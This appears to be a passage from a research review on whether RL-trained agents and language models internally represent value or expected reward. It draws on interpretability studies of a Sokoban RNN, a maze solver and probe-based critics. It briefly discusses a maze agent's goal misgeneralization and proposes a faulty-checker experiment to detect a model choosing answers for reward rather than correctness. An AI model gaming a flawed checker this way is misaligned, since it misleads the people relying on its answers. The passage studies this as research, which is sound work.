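To test whether the agent follows these plans, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations in 10,000 recorded situations to indicate a different move. They counted an edit as successful if it could make the agent take an alternative action:

| What the edit changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, stored across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, stored at the agent's square | 98.9% |
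| Planned moves of boxes and agent | 88.1% |
| Planned moves of boxes | 86.3% |
| Planned moves of the agent | 53.2% |
| Planned moves of boxes, using an earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Planned moves of the agent, using an earlier probe | 20.7% |

The channels in the first two rows are almost the network's output, so those results reveal little about how it chooses. The result for box moves is more informative. The score for agent moves is lower partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included situations where it was.

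The probes came from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The 82.5% success rate counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions works. Averaged over individual edits, the rate was 49.3%. The edits seemed to fail when the new move would have led to an obvious dead end. This could mean that the network checks the consequences of a move, but the paper offers a simpler explanation. Each edit changed the plan on only one square, so it may have contradicted the rest of the plan.

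Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, while leaving their current computations intact. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The scores in the table have no random edits to compare with. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, included this control in experiments on a DRC agent of their own. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short one. The edits used the weights of linear probes to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the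 plan. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Edited layer | Walking: probe | Walking: random | Pushing: probe | Pushing: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between random vectors, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points on the walking levels. The 56% effect in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it would look without this control. Still, the probe's edits did better than random edits in every comparison, which is good evidence that the agent uses its plan.

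The edits removed the short route from the plan instead of making it look less rewarding, so their effect isn't evidence that the agent uses an estimate of how good the plan is. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their evidence for evaluation comes from examples where the decoded plan switches from an appealing but blocked route to a longer one, or where boxes swap targets. They didn't identify an evaluation that they could edit.

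### Is a plan's strength an estimate of return?

The negative signals that travel back from dead ends are the closest thing to such an evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative, then made the neighbour's activation positive. In 512 levels, this kept the planned move from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions. The test measured changes in the plan, not in the agent's moves, but the other experiments show that the plan guides the moves.

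The signal therefore works somewhat like value, since information about the end of a path changes the choice at its beginning. But it could indicate only that the path is blocked. To find out whether a plan's strength also reflects return, we need a case in which the strongest plan isn't the most rewarding one.

Taufeeque and colleagues created such a case with a box that could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both paths planned to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer path. The kernels that extend straight lines had made that path's activation stronger when it reached the target. When the researchers left three squares to plan on the longer path and two on the shorter one, the network chose the shorter path.

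The agent loses 0.1 per step and was trained with γ = 0.97, so an accurate estimate of return would favour the shorter path in both cases. If this were the last box and every step were a push, the return would be about 8.5 for the shorter path and 6.5 for the longer one. In normal play, plans grow from nothing at one square per update, so the shorter path usually connects first. The agent can therefore prefer short paths without representing their length. The experiment put the network in an artificial state, so it doesn't show that the agent often takes long routes.

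Other influences on a plan's strength are also largely unrelated to return. In the level with two equally good routes, "down" beat "right" because its channel reinforces itself slightly more. Activation also fades as a path gets longer. This resembles discounting, but on boards much larger than those in training, it makes the plan break off before it is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed. Discounting should make a distant goal less attractive than a nearby one, but shouldn't prevent the agent from finding the only solution.

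On the other hand, whether a plan works determines most of its return in Sokoban. The agent gets 1 for each of the four boxes it places and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. Without discounting, solving a level in 30 steps earns 11 and solving it in 40 earns 10, while placing three boxes and running out of time after 120 steps earns −9. A signal that only separated working plans from failing ones would therefore be a crude but useful guide to return. However, the network plans for each box separately, and a route that works for one box may block another. Path strength is therefore best understood as a rough score for pushing one box in one direction, meaningful only relative to the alternatives. It resembles a comparison of Q-values more than an estimate of V. Training the network on levels where some targets were worth more than others would be a better test, because two working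 plans could then have very different returns.

The researchers have changed how they describe the network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing the predicted values of several plans, because attempts to find such values had failed. The full title of *Interpreting learned search* later included the phrase "a transition model and value function". Its abstract says only that the activations are "analogous" to a value function, but its discussion refers to the network's "learned value function" and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. By December 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had retitled the paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which names the mechanisms without calling any of them a value function. The new title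 is safer because the experiments establish the mechanisms more firmly than their interpretation as a value function.

### The critic's share in the plan

In the Sokoban network, the actor and critic share all their weights except those of the last layer. Both outputs depend on the same final memory state, through a shared hidden layer of 256 units. The critic's loss, with a weight of 0.25, therefore trained the path channels along with the actor's loss.

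Training the critic may have encouraged planning, because the value of a Sokoban position depends on how many steps the agent still needs, which is hard to predict without a plan. The 2024 study's probes for the critic's output fit this account, as they were probably counting the squares that the agent would still step on. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7–99.7% of the output's variance, and probes that read only each channel's average across the board explained nearly as much. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0–79.2%. Channel averages are enough to compute such a count, and the network probably computes the critic's estimate the same way.

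If so, the network estimates V from the plan instead of using V to choose the plan. The contest between paths would then be a separate evaluation, which the actor does use. But we can't tell whether the actor's loss alone would have produced it. Training the same network while blocking the critic's gradient from the shared layers would answer this. If the path channels and the backtracking signals still appeared, the case that the actor developed its own evaluation would be much stronger.

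### Steering a maze solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected an agent without identifying any value estimate. The agent had been trained with PPO to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

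About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that were active at the location of the cheese. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, in one of these channels, often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. It was hard to steer the agent to some places, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

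They also replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, this changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. As a control, they did the same with 11 randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in action probabilities across all squares:

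| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect, and only their effect grows when the cheese is in a different place. But most of the change occurs even when the location is the same, so these channels also carry other information. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. The average effect is smaller than the effect where the routes diverge, because the average includes many squares where the cheese's location hardly matters.

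These edits change where the agent goes as if they had moved the cheese, but they don't show that the agent estimates what reaching the cheese is worth. To look for something more like motivation, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector usually made the agent behave as if there were no cheese. Adding it didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, though we might expect it to if the vector represented how valuable the cheese was. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Both results suggest that the vector mainly encodes the presence of cheese in a particular place.

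Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent avoid the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority, which would be closer to value. But they made the vector by comparing a maze whose path extended farther into the corner with the original maze, so the vector might simply indicate that such a path exists.

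The agent's choices between cheese and corner also only partly fit an estimate of return. Return depends on how many steps away the cheese is, and the agent was less likely to go for cheese that was more steps away. But it was also less likely to go for cheese that was farther away in a straight line, even if the number of steps was the same. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance, although the two distances contributed about equally to their statistical model. Its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.7% without the straight-line distance and to 81.9% without the number of steps.

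A follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as directions, such as "go up" or "go right". These channels often pointed towards the top-right area even when the cheese was elsewhere. The known parts of the network therefore convert locations into directions, and no step that compares returns has been identified. The unexplained parts could contain such a step, since the agent somehow chooses between the cheese and the corner. But two learned tendencies, each stronger when its target is near, could also produce that choice. The maze solver is good evidence that an actor can use a representation of a goal, but unlike the Sokoban network, it provides little evidence that the actor evaluates its options.

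## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning represent expected reward?

Language models' activations carry information about how likely the models are to succeed, and probes can read it. When the reward comes from checking the answer, this likelihood is the model's expected reward. But the information is also present in models that never had a critic and, to some extent, in a model that had only been pretrained, so reinforcement learning need not have created it. Some evidence also suggests that a model uses an estimate of success in determining whether to reconsider its approach, which is different from having reward as a goal.

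### A language model as an actor

A language model is an actor that chooses one token at a time. In a typical training task, a program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the value of the text so far is the probability that the model will answer correctly. If the model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the prompt has a value of 0.6. If it then makes a mistake that it rarely corrects, the value might fall to 0.1.

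Many reasoning models are trained with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic. If a probe can decode expected reward from such a model's activations, the model can't have learned to represent it from a critic.

### A probe in place of the critic

Choi and colleagues went further and used a probe to train the model. In their method, POISE, the probe is a linear regression with three kinds of input: the model's average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt, the same average for the last few tokens of its reasoning, and the average entropy of its token probabilities, which is high when probability is spread across many tokens. The probe is trained to predict the success rate of other answers to the same prompt, so it learns to estimate how hard the prompt is for the model, not whether the current answer is right.

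They compared the probe with a separate critic that started as a copy of the model. Both learned from the same 4,096 examples and then predicted success rates on new prompts. The probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the actual rates in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including these:

| Model | Task | Critic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.87 |
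| Qwen3-4B | Coding | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Coding | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The critic was at a disadvantage because it saw only the prompt, while the probe also saw an answer. The probe was much less accurate when it used only the prompt's hidden states. A few thousand examples may also be too few to retrain a network with billions of parameters. The comparison shows that information about success is easy to read from the actor, but it doesn't show that the actor holds more of this information than a good critic could learn.

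Some of this information is available from the model's output probabilities alone. Their entropy predicted success better than the prompt's hidden states did, and it is evidently higher on problems the model tends to get wrong.

The probe's accuracy stayed steady during training, even as the model improved. This shows that success remained decodable, but because Choi and colleagues refitted the probe at every step, the way the model encoded success may have changed.

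### Why the baseline comes from a second answer

The probe's prediction for an answer depends on that answer, so it can't be the answer's baseline. POISE samples two answers to each prompt and uses the prediction from each as the baseline for the other.

Suppose instead that the baseline for an answer y is b(y), the prediction from that same answer. The expected update is then

E[(R(y) − b(y)) ∇log π(y)] = ∇E[R(y) − b(y)]

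with b held fixed as a function of the answer. Training would raise the reward but also lower the probe's prediction, so the model would learn to write answers that look unpromising. For example, if the probe predicts 0.7 for a confident answer and 0.3 for a hesitant one, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.3 if it is confident and 0.7 if it is hesitant. With the prediction from an independent second answer, the baseline cancels on average, as it should.

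Choi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with different baselines. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of the baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.8 |
| Probe on the same answer | 40.7 |
| Probe on the prompt only | 47.5 |
| Separate critic, with PPO | 49.3 |
| Probe on a second answer | 50.1 |

With a second answer per prompt, the same number of answers covers half as many prompts. The second answer was still worthwhile here, since the prompt-only probe did worse despite training on twice as many prompts per update.

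In training that also covered subjects such as coding, science and logic, POISE scored 58.1 and PPO 57.2 with Qwen3-4B; with a second model, they scored 49.9 and 49.3. These gaps are too small to show that the probe is better than a critic, but a linear readout of the actor can evidently replace the critic. However, the training algorithm uses the readout, and the model never receives the probe's prediction. POISE would work just as well if the model made no use of the information the probe reads.

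### Value neurons and prediction-error neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for individual units, or coordinates of the hidden state, that carry information about success. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the final reward and required its estimates at neighbouring tokens to agree. Then they removed the units to which the probe gave the least weight. Before the model began its answer, the probe predicted success about as well from 1% of the units in a layer as from all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining units "value neurons".

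These early predictions were only moderately accurate. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Over four models and two sets of questions, predictions from value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for predictions from question length alone. For the smallest model, question length did better on both sets. The comparison also favours the value neurons somewhat, because it uses the number of units that gave the best result. At the end of an answer, when the model can use its own reasoning, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

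Xu and colleagues used a second probe to look for prediction errors, meaning changes in the chance of success as the model writes. They measured these changes by stopping answers after each paragraph and sampling several continuations. They call the units that predict the changes "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the larger changes averaged only 0.28 across layers.

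Even so, using the probe to choose between paragraphs improved accuracy. Three models each wrote four versions of every next paragraph and kept the one the probe rated highest. Their average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they kept a random version. Choosing by implicit reward, calculated from how much reinforcement learning had changed the log-probabilities, gave 63.5%.

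### What happens without the value neurons

To find out whether the model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the units in a single layer to zero. They did this separately for layers 2 to 5 of a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged the results:

| Units deleted | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units from a probe that predicts the next token | 76.4% |
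| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

Deleting the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% but did little harm to factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

These units clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter because they represent value. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should become worse at judging when to check its work or try another method, but it should still be able to do arithmetic. Deleting the value neurons in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%, which suggests that the deletion broke something more basic. The contrast with factual recall could also come from the length of the answers, since a small disturbance has hundreds of chances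 to cause an error in a long derivation but only a few in a name or a date.

Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and point out another possible explanation. Some units in language models have far larger activations than the rest, and deleting them can disrupt the whole network. The value neurons may overlap with these units. In layer 2, deleting value neurons reduced MATH500 accuracy to 37.0%, while deleting any of four other kinds of unusually influential components left it at 65.8% or higher. This is evidence against large activations being the full explanation, but deleting value neurons did the least damage in layer 2, and Xu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the other layers.

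It is also uncertain whether a probe trained on a different sample of answers would select the same units. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

### Was the information there before reinforcement learning?

Learning how hard problems are helps a model predict its pretraining text. Textbooks put hard exercises last, people on forums say when they are stuck, and competition problems have a recognizable style. A probe could combine such cues to predict success even if the model had never received a reward.

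Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested several models with linear probes that read the activations after the question and before the answer. One was the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has only been pretrained. Its probe predicted with an AUC of 0.85 whether the majority of five answers would be correct, compared with 0.69 for question length and 0.65 for a model based on the question's words. But when the model gave only its single most likely answer, the probe's AUC was 0.68, lower than the 0.73 for question length. A pretrained model can therefore hold a good deal of information about its own success, though mixed results from one small model are weak evidence.

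They also compared a model's own success with how hard students find the same problems, using about 4,000 questions from a school mathematics competition. The table shows the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and each measure for GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose reasoning effort can be adjusted:

| Reasoning effort | Difficulty for students | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
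| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Difficulty for students was easier to decode than the model's own success. We might expect the reverse if reinforcement learning had built a precise estimate of expected reward, so this result fits the pretraining explanation. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the success rates came from only five answers per question, and at high effort the model solves most problems, which leaves little variation to predict.

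The activations do contain something specific to the model. At every level of effort, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted the model's failures better with the probe than with the students' results. However, they trained the probe on the model's own failures. If the model is bad at geometry, the probe can learn to give geometry questions a low score, even if the model represents only the topic.

Probes that work on new kinds of questions are harder to explain this way. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their scores were strongly related to whether a model replied "I don't know". Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the method did much worse in mathematics. The models may have a general representation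 of whether they can recall a fact, but not of whether they can solve a mathematics problem.

### Before and after training

Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of a pretrained model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with those of two models that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. Their measure of overlap implies that the pretrained model shares about 44% of its top 1% of units with one of these models and 45% with the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The two reinforcement-trained models share only about 38% with each other, as we would expect if each had inherited the same units and then changed some of them.

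This overlap supports the pretraining explanation, though units with large activations could also produce it if they survive further training. It also concerns only where the information is, not how much there is. POISE partly addresses the amount. Its probe predicted success about equally well throughout training, so reinforcement learning didn't noticeably add to what a linear probe could read. But Qwen3-4B had already been through a lot of training beyond pretraining when the experiment began.

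Tuning can make related information easier for probes to detect. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) compared two chat models with their pretrained versions and found that probes detected truthfulness and answer quality better in the chat models. The difference was larger for Llama-2-chat, whose training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, than for Mistral-instruct, which was tuned only on example answers. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

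*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models represent the feedback they were trained on. Three small models were trained with PPO to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with rewards based on a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. If the models had learned these ratings, a probe should be able to recover them from the activations. The rank correlations between the probes' predictions and the ratings were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and only the last was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.09 on this measure means putting about 55% of word pairs in the right order. However, the probes correctly identified 76–92% of words as positive or negative, which is hard to reconcile with such low correlations if both results cover the same words.

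In models tuned with DPO, Marks and colleagues' probes separated texts that the feedback favoured from texts it disfavoured with at least 99.8% accuracy. The task was easy because the texts were rewrites that differed in features such as toxicity, which a model could probably recognize without any feedback. They didn't run the same probes on the models before tuning, so the result doesn't show what the feedback added.

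### Predicting success and wanting reward

A model could estimate its chance of success without choosing actions to raise that estimate, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. As before, testing whether the estimate guides the model's choices requires changing the estimate and observing what the model does.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) derived a direction in Qwen3-8B's activation space that should point from "not there yet" to "on the right track". They started from 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt was right. They then took the first paragraph after the assistant had worked out the rule and subtracted the model's average activations before the dash from those after it.

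Moving the activations along this direction while the model solved competition problems had the effects expected of an estimate of success. Moving them towards high value made the model backtrack less and say more often that an unfinished solution would turn out correct. Moving them towards low value did the reverse. When asked whether the solution would turn out *incorrect*, the model said "yes" less often at high value, so the edit wasn't simply promoting that word. In coding tasks, high value led to shorter programs with fewer comments.

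This is better evidence that a model uses an estimate of success than the drop in accuracy after deleting value neurons, because the changes are specific and go both ways. The direction might partly represent being nearly finished, since the tokens after the dash are also closer to the end of the paragraph, and being nearly finished would also discourage backtracking and long explanations. But closeness to the end doesn't easily explain why the direction also distinguishes working programs from the same programs with their lines shuffled.

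Training on preferences can change what this estimate responds to. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value of the options in 21% of trials, which is close to chance. After training, it did in 36.2%, although DPO has no critic and doesn't train the model to predict reward. The effect also spread to unrelated work. When told to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote programs with fewer comments, as if they were more confident in the code.

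However, raising the value of a word in the user's list didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable the word is. The estimate seems to influence whether the model carries on or reconsiders, but there is no sign that the model uses it to compare options.

Even an estimate that guided such comparisons might be of correctness rather than reward, because the two coincide when the checker works properly. To separate them, an experimenter could train a model using a checker with a known fault, such as accepting any answer that ends in a certain phrase. An estimate of reward should then be high for wrong answers that end in the phrase, while an estimate of correctness should be low. If the model also used the phrase more when the experimenter raised the estimate attached to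 it, and less when the experimenter lowered that estimate, this would be evidence that the model was choosing its answers for the reward.

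## Do actors choose the actions their critics rate highest?

Actors often don't choose the actions their critics rate highest. In several experiments, agents did much better when they used a critic to select or adjust the actor's actions at run time. The gain depends on how the actor was trained. Using a critic this way can also lead to worse choices, especially when it rates actions unlike those in its training data.

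### Three ways to consult a critic

If an actor had absorbed everything its critic's estimates imply about which action is best, consulting the critic while acting would add nothing. There are three common ways to consult it:

- **Best-of-N sampling:** the actor proposes N actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q.
- **Moving up the slope:** the agent replaces the actor's action a with a + β∇ₐQ(s,a), where β sets the size of the step.
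- **Search with V:** the agent compares the values of the states that different actions lead to. This requires knowing the next state, which is easy for a language model because the next state is the text so far plus the new token.

Adding c(s) to the critic's output doesn't change best-of-N sampling or slope steps, just as it doesn't change DDPG's updates, so neither method can show whether the actor represents V. A perfect critic would not improve the assembly-line actor with two internal states, even though that actor has no estimate of return.

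A gain shows that the critic has usable information that the actor's choices don't reflect, but the actor may still contain that information. In the rich state, where the actions have Q values of 10 and 8, an ideal soft actor-critic actor takes the better action 88% of the time and averages 9.76. Taking the better of two samples raises the average to 9.97, but always taking the actor's most probable action would raise it to 10. The actor already ranks the actions correctly and sometimes takes the worse one only because its training rewards randomness. A fair test should therefore compare against the actor's most probable action.

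### Stuck on the lower peak

Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, and a perfect critic gives Q(a) as the larger of 6 − 40(a + 0.5)² and 10 − 40(a − 0.5)². Q has a peak of 6 at −0.5 and a peak of 10 at 0.5, with a valley at −0.05. With small steps, a DDPG actor that starts at −0.1 climbs to the lower peak, while one that starts at 0 climbs to the higher peak. The slope at −0.5 is zero, so training leaves the first actor there, although the action 0.5 would return 4 more.

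Moving the action up the critic's slope at run time doesn't help, for the same reason. Best-of-N sampling helps only if the samples are spread widely enough, because an action must lie between about 0.18 and 0.82 to have a Q above 6. If the agent adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the actor's action, almost no samples land in that range. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% do, so 16 samples include at least one about 74% of the time. The actor could still contain an accurate estimate that its usual action returns 6, and lack only the information that a distant action is better.

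Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, found this problem in trained agents. They restricted simulated movement tasks so that only actions inside certain regions had any effect, which gave Q several peaks. In a restricted pendulum task, a TD3 actor settled on one of the lower peaks. In the ordinary pendulum task, Q had a simpler shape and a single actor was enough.

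The remedy Jain and colleagues propose, SAVO, trains several actors in sequence. Each later actor is trained to maximize a version of Q that is flat below the best value found so far, so it has fewer low peaks to get stuck on. The agent then takes the proposed action with the highest Q. When they removed the extra actors from a fully trained three-actor agent and kept the same critic, its performance fell considerably. The remaining actor couldn't find the best actions even with a near-optimal Q.

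Soft actor-critic did better than TD3 on the difficult tasks but worse than SAVO, so a stochastic policy doesn't fully solve the problem of local maxima. However, Jain and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected the critic's estimates to have several peaks. On ordinary movement tasks, SAVO and the single actor did equally well, so local maxima can't explain every gap between an actor and its critic.

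### The same critic, different actors

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. They wanted to know whether such agents are held back more by inaccurate critics or by actors that make poor use of them. They trained each critic without an actor, then derived a policy from it in three ways:

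- AWR (advantage-weighted regression) imitates actions in the dataset, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher advantages.
- DDPG+BC follows the slope of Q, as DDPG does, but also trains the actor to stay close to the dataset's actions.
- SfBC trains an actor only to imitate the dataset, then uses best-of-N sampling at run time.

They varied the amount of data for the critic and the actor separately, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. The table shows average scores in four of them, using critics trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of good behaviour from the dataset's own actions:

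| Environment | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and critic. The method for deriving the policy often mattered more than the method for training the critic, though not in the large maze.

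AWR actors make limited use of the critic because they can only blend actions from the dataset, while DDPG+BC actors can move beyond them. A few actions can also dominate AWR's training, since one with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². The success of DDPG+BC shows that training through the slope of Q can transfer a lot of the critic's information into the actor's choices. In most environments, DDPG+BC worked better than letting the critic choose among an imitator's proposals.

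### Reranking a trained actor's proposals

A more direct test is to let an actor's own critic choose among its proposals after training. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an actor trained on a fixed dataset alongside an IQL critic. For comparison, they used a critic to choose among proposals from an actor that had only imitated the data. The table shows success rates on a simulated puzzle task:

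| Proposals per step | Actor trained with the critic | Actor trained only to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| 32 | 66.2% | 76.4% |

The trained actor's success rate doubled when the critic chose between just two of the actor's proposals, so the actor's own choices clearly didn't reflect everything in the critic. Drawing more proposals is unlikely to explain the gain by itself, because on another task, picking at random from 32 of an imitator's proposals gave a success rate of 6.7%, about the same as taking a single proposal. But Lin and colleagues don't report how the trained actor does with its most probable action, so some of the gain could come from removing randomness.

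They interpret the trained actor's decline beyond its best result as a sign that critic errors had distorted the actor during training. The evidence for this is weak, because the 71.6% has a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Success also declined with an actor that had never learned from a critic, from 77.1% with four proposals to 62.4% with 32 on a task with two cubes. A larger set of proposals is more likely to include an action that the critic overrates, however the actor was trained.

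*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic's slope instead. Its policies generate an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it over several steps. At each step, the paper's method, QGF, predicts the finished action, calculates the slope of Q there and nudges the unfinished action in that direction.

One experiment used a critic trained alongside an actor by the QAM algorithm to guide a policy that had been trained only to imitate data. Across 20 tasks, the guided policy did better on average than QAM's own actor, so the critic held information that QAM had not fully used to improve its actor's choices. But when all the methods used the same IQL critic, the best trained actor did nearly as well as QGF, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

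### Searching with PPO's value model

The experiments in *Don't throw away your value model!* used a version of GPT-2 trained with PPO to continue negative texts in a positive tone. The method looks ahead with V, using Monte Carlo tree search. For each new token, it runs 50 simulations through a tree of possible continuations. At each branch, a simulation follows the token with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · π(a|s) · √N(s)/(1 + N(s′))

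N is the number of earlier visits to a state, s′ is the text after the token, and c sets the weight of the actor's probabilities. The search favours tokens that have led to high values or that the actor gives high probability, but it also tries tokens it has rarely visited. When it reaches a new partial text, it evaluates it with V and uses the result to update the estimates along the path. After the last simulation, it picks a token according to how often it visited each one.

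| Method | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| PPO actor, sampled normally | 52.4% |
| One candidate per token | 64.1% |
| V applied one token ahead | 62.5% |
| Search with the reward model instead of V | 81.0% |
| Search with V | 86.7% |
| PPO actor after 500 training steps instead of 100 | 75.5% |
| PPO actor after 1,000 training steps | 86.3% |
| Search with V after 1,000 training steps | 96.2% |

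Search raised the success rate by 34 points, but about a third of that gain doesn't require the critic. With one candidate per token, the method always takes the actor's most probable token, which gives a success rate of 64.1%. The continuations were also much more repetitive.

Longer training closed most of the remaining gap but made the text somewhat less fluent, so the original actor evidently hadn't finished learning from its reward. Search still added about ten points after 1,000 steps. The actor could have learned the critic's estimates and still benefited from search, because V measures how well the *current* actor would continue. Even if the actor always chose the token with the highest Q, looking several tokens ahead can find a better continuation than it would usually write.

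Applying V only one token ahead comes closer to testing what the actor has learned, and it did no better than choosing the actor's most probable tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the one-token method used different sampling settings and produced less fluent text. In a chatbot task, it lowered the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89, while full search raised it only to 1.75. The benefit therefore seems to depend on combining V with search, and it varies greatly between tasks.

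Using V to choose among 50 complete continuations didn't improve the success rate, which was 51.5%. Choosing by the reward model gave 72.2%. PPO trains V to judge unfinished texts, so its estimates needn't match the reward once a text is complete.

### Choosing actions for robots

Critics can also improve policies that have never learned from them. In *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024), a single critic trained on recorded robot demonstrations reranked the actions proposed by five existing robot policies and improved all five. The paper reports an 82% improvement in tasks on real robots. Because these policies had never trained on the critic's estimates, the result doesn't show that an actor failed to learn from its critic.

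*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a critic to improve Pi0.5, the robot policy from the earlier probing experiments, at picking up objects in simulated homes. Best-of-N sampling left the policy unchanged and used a critic to select from 32 proposed actions. OGPO trained the policy to produce actions with higher Q values. Both improved on the original policy, and OGPO generally did better. Unlike best-of-N sampling, OGPO can change which actions the policy proposes.

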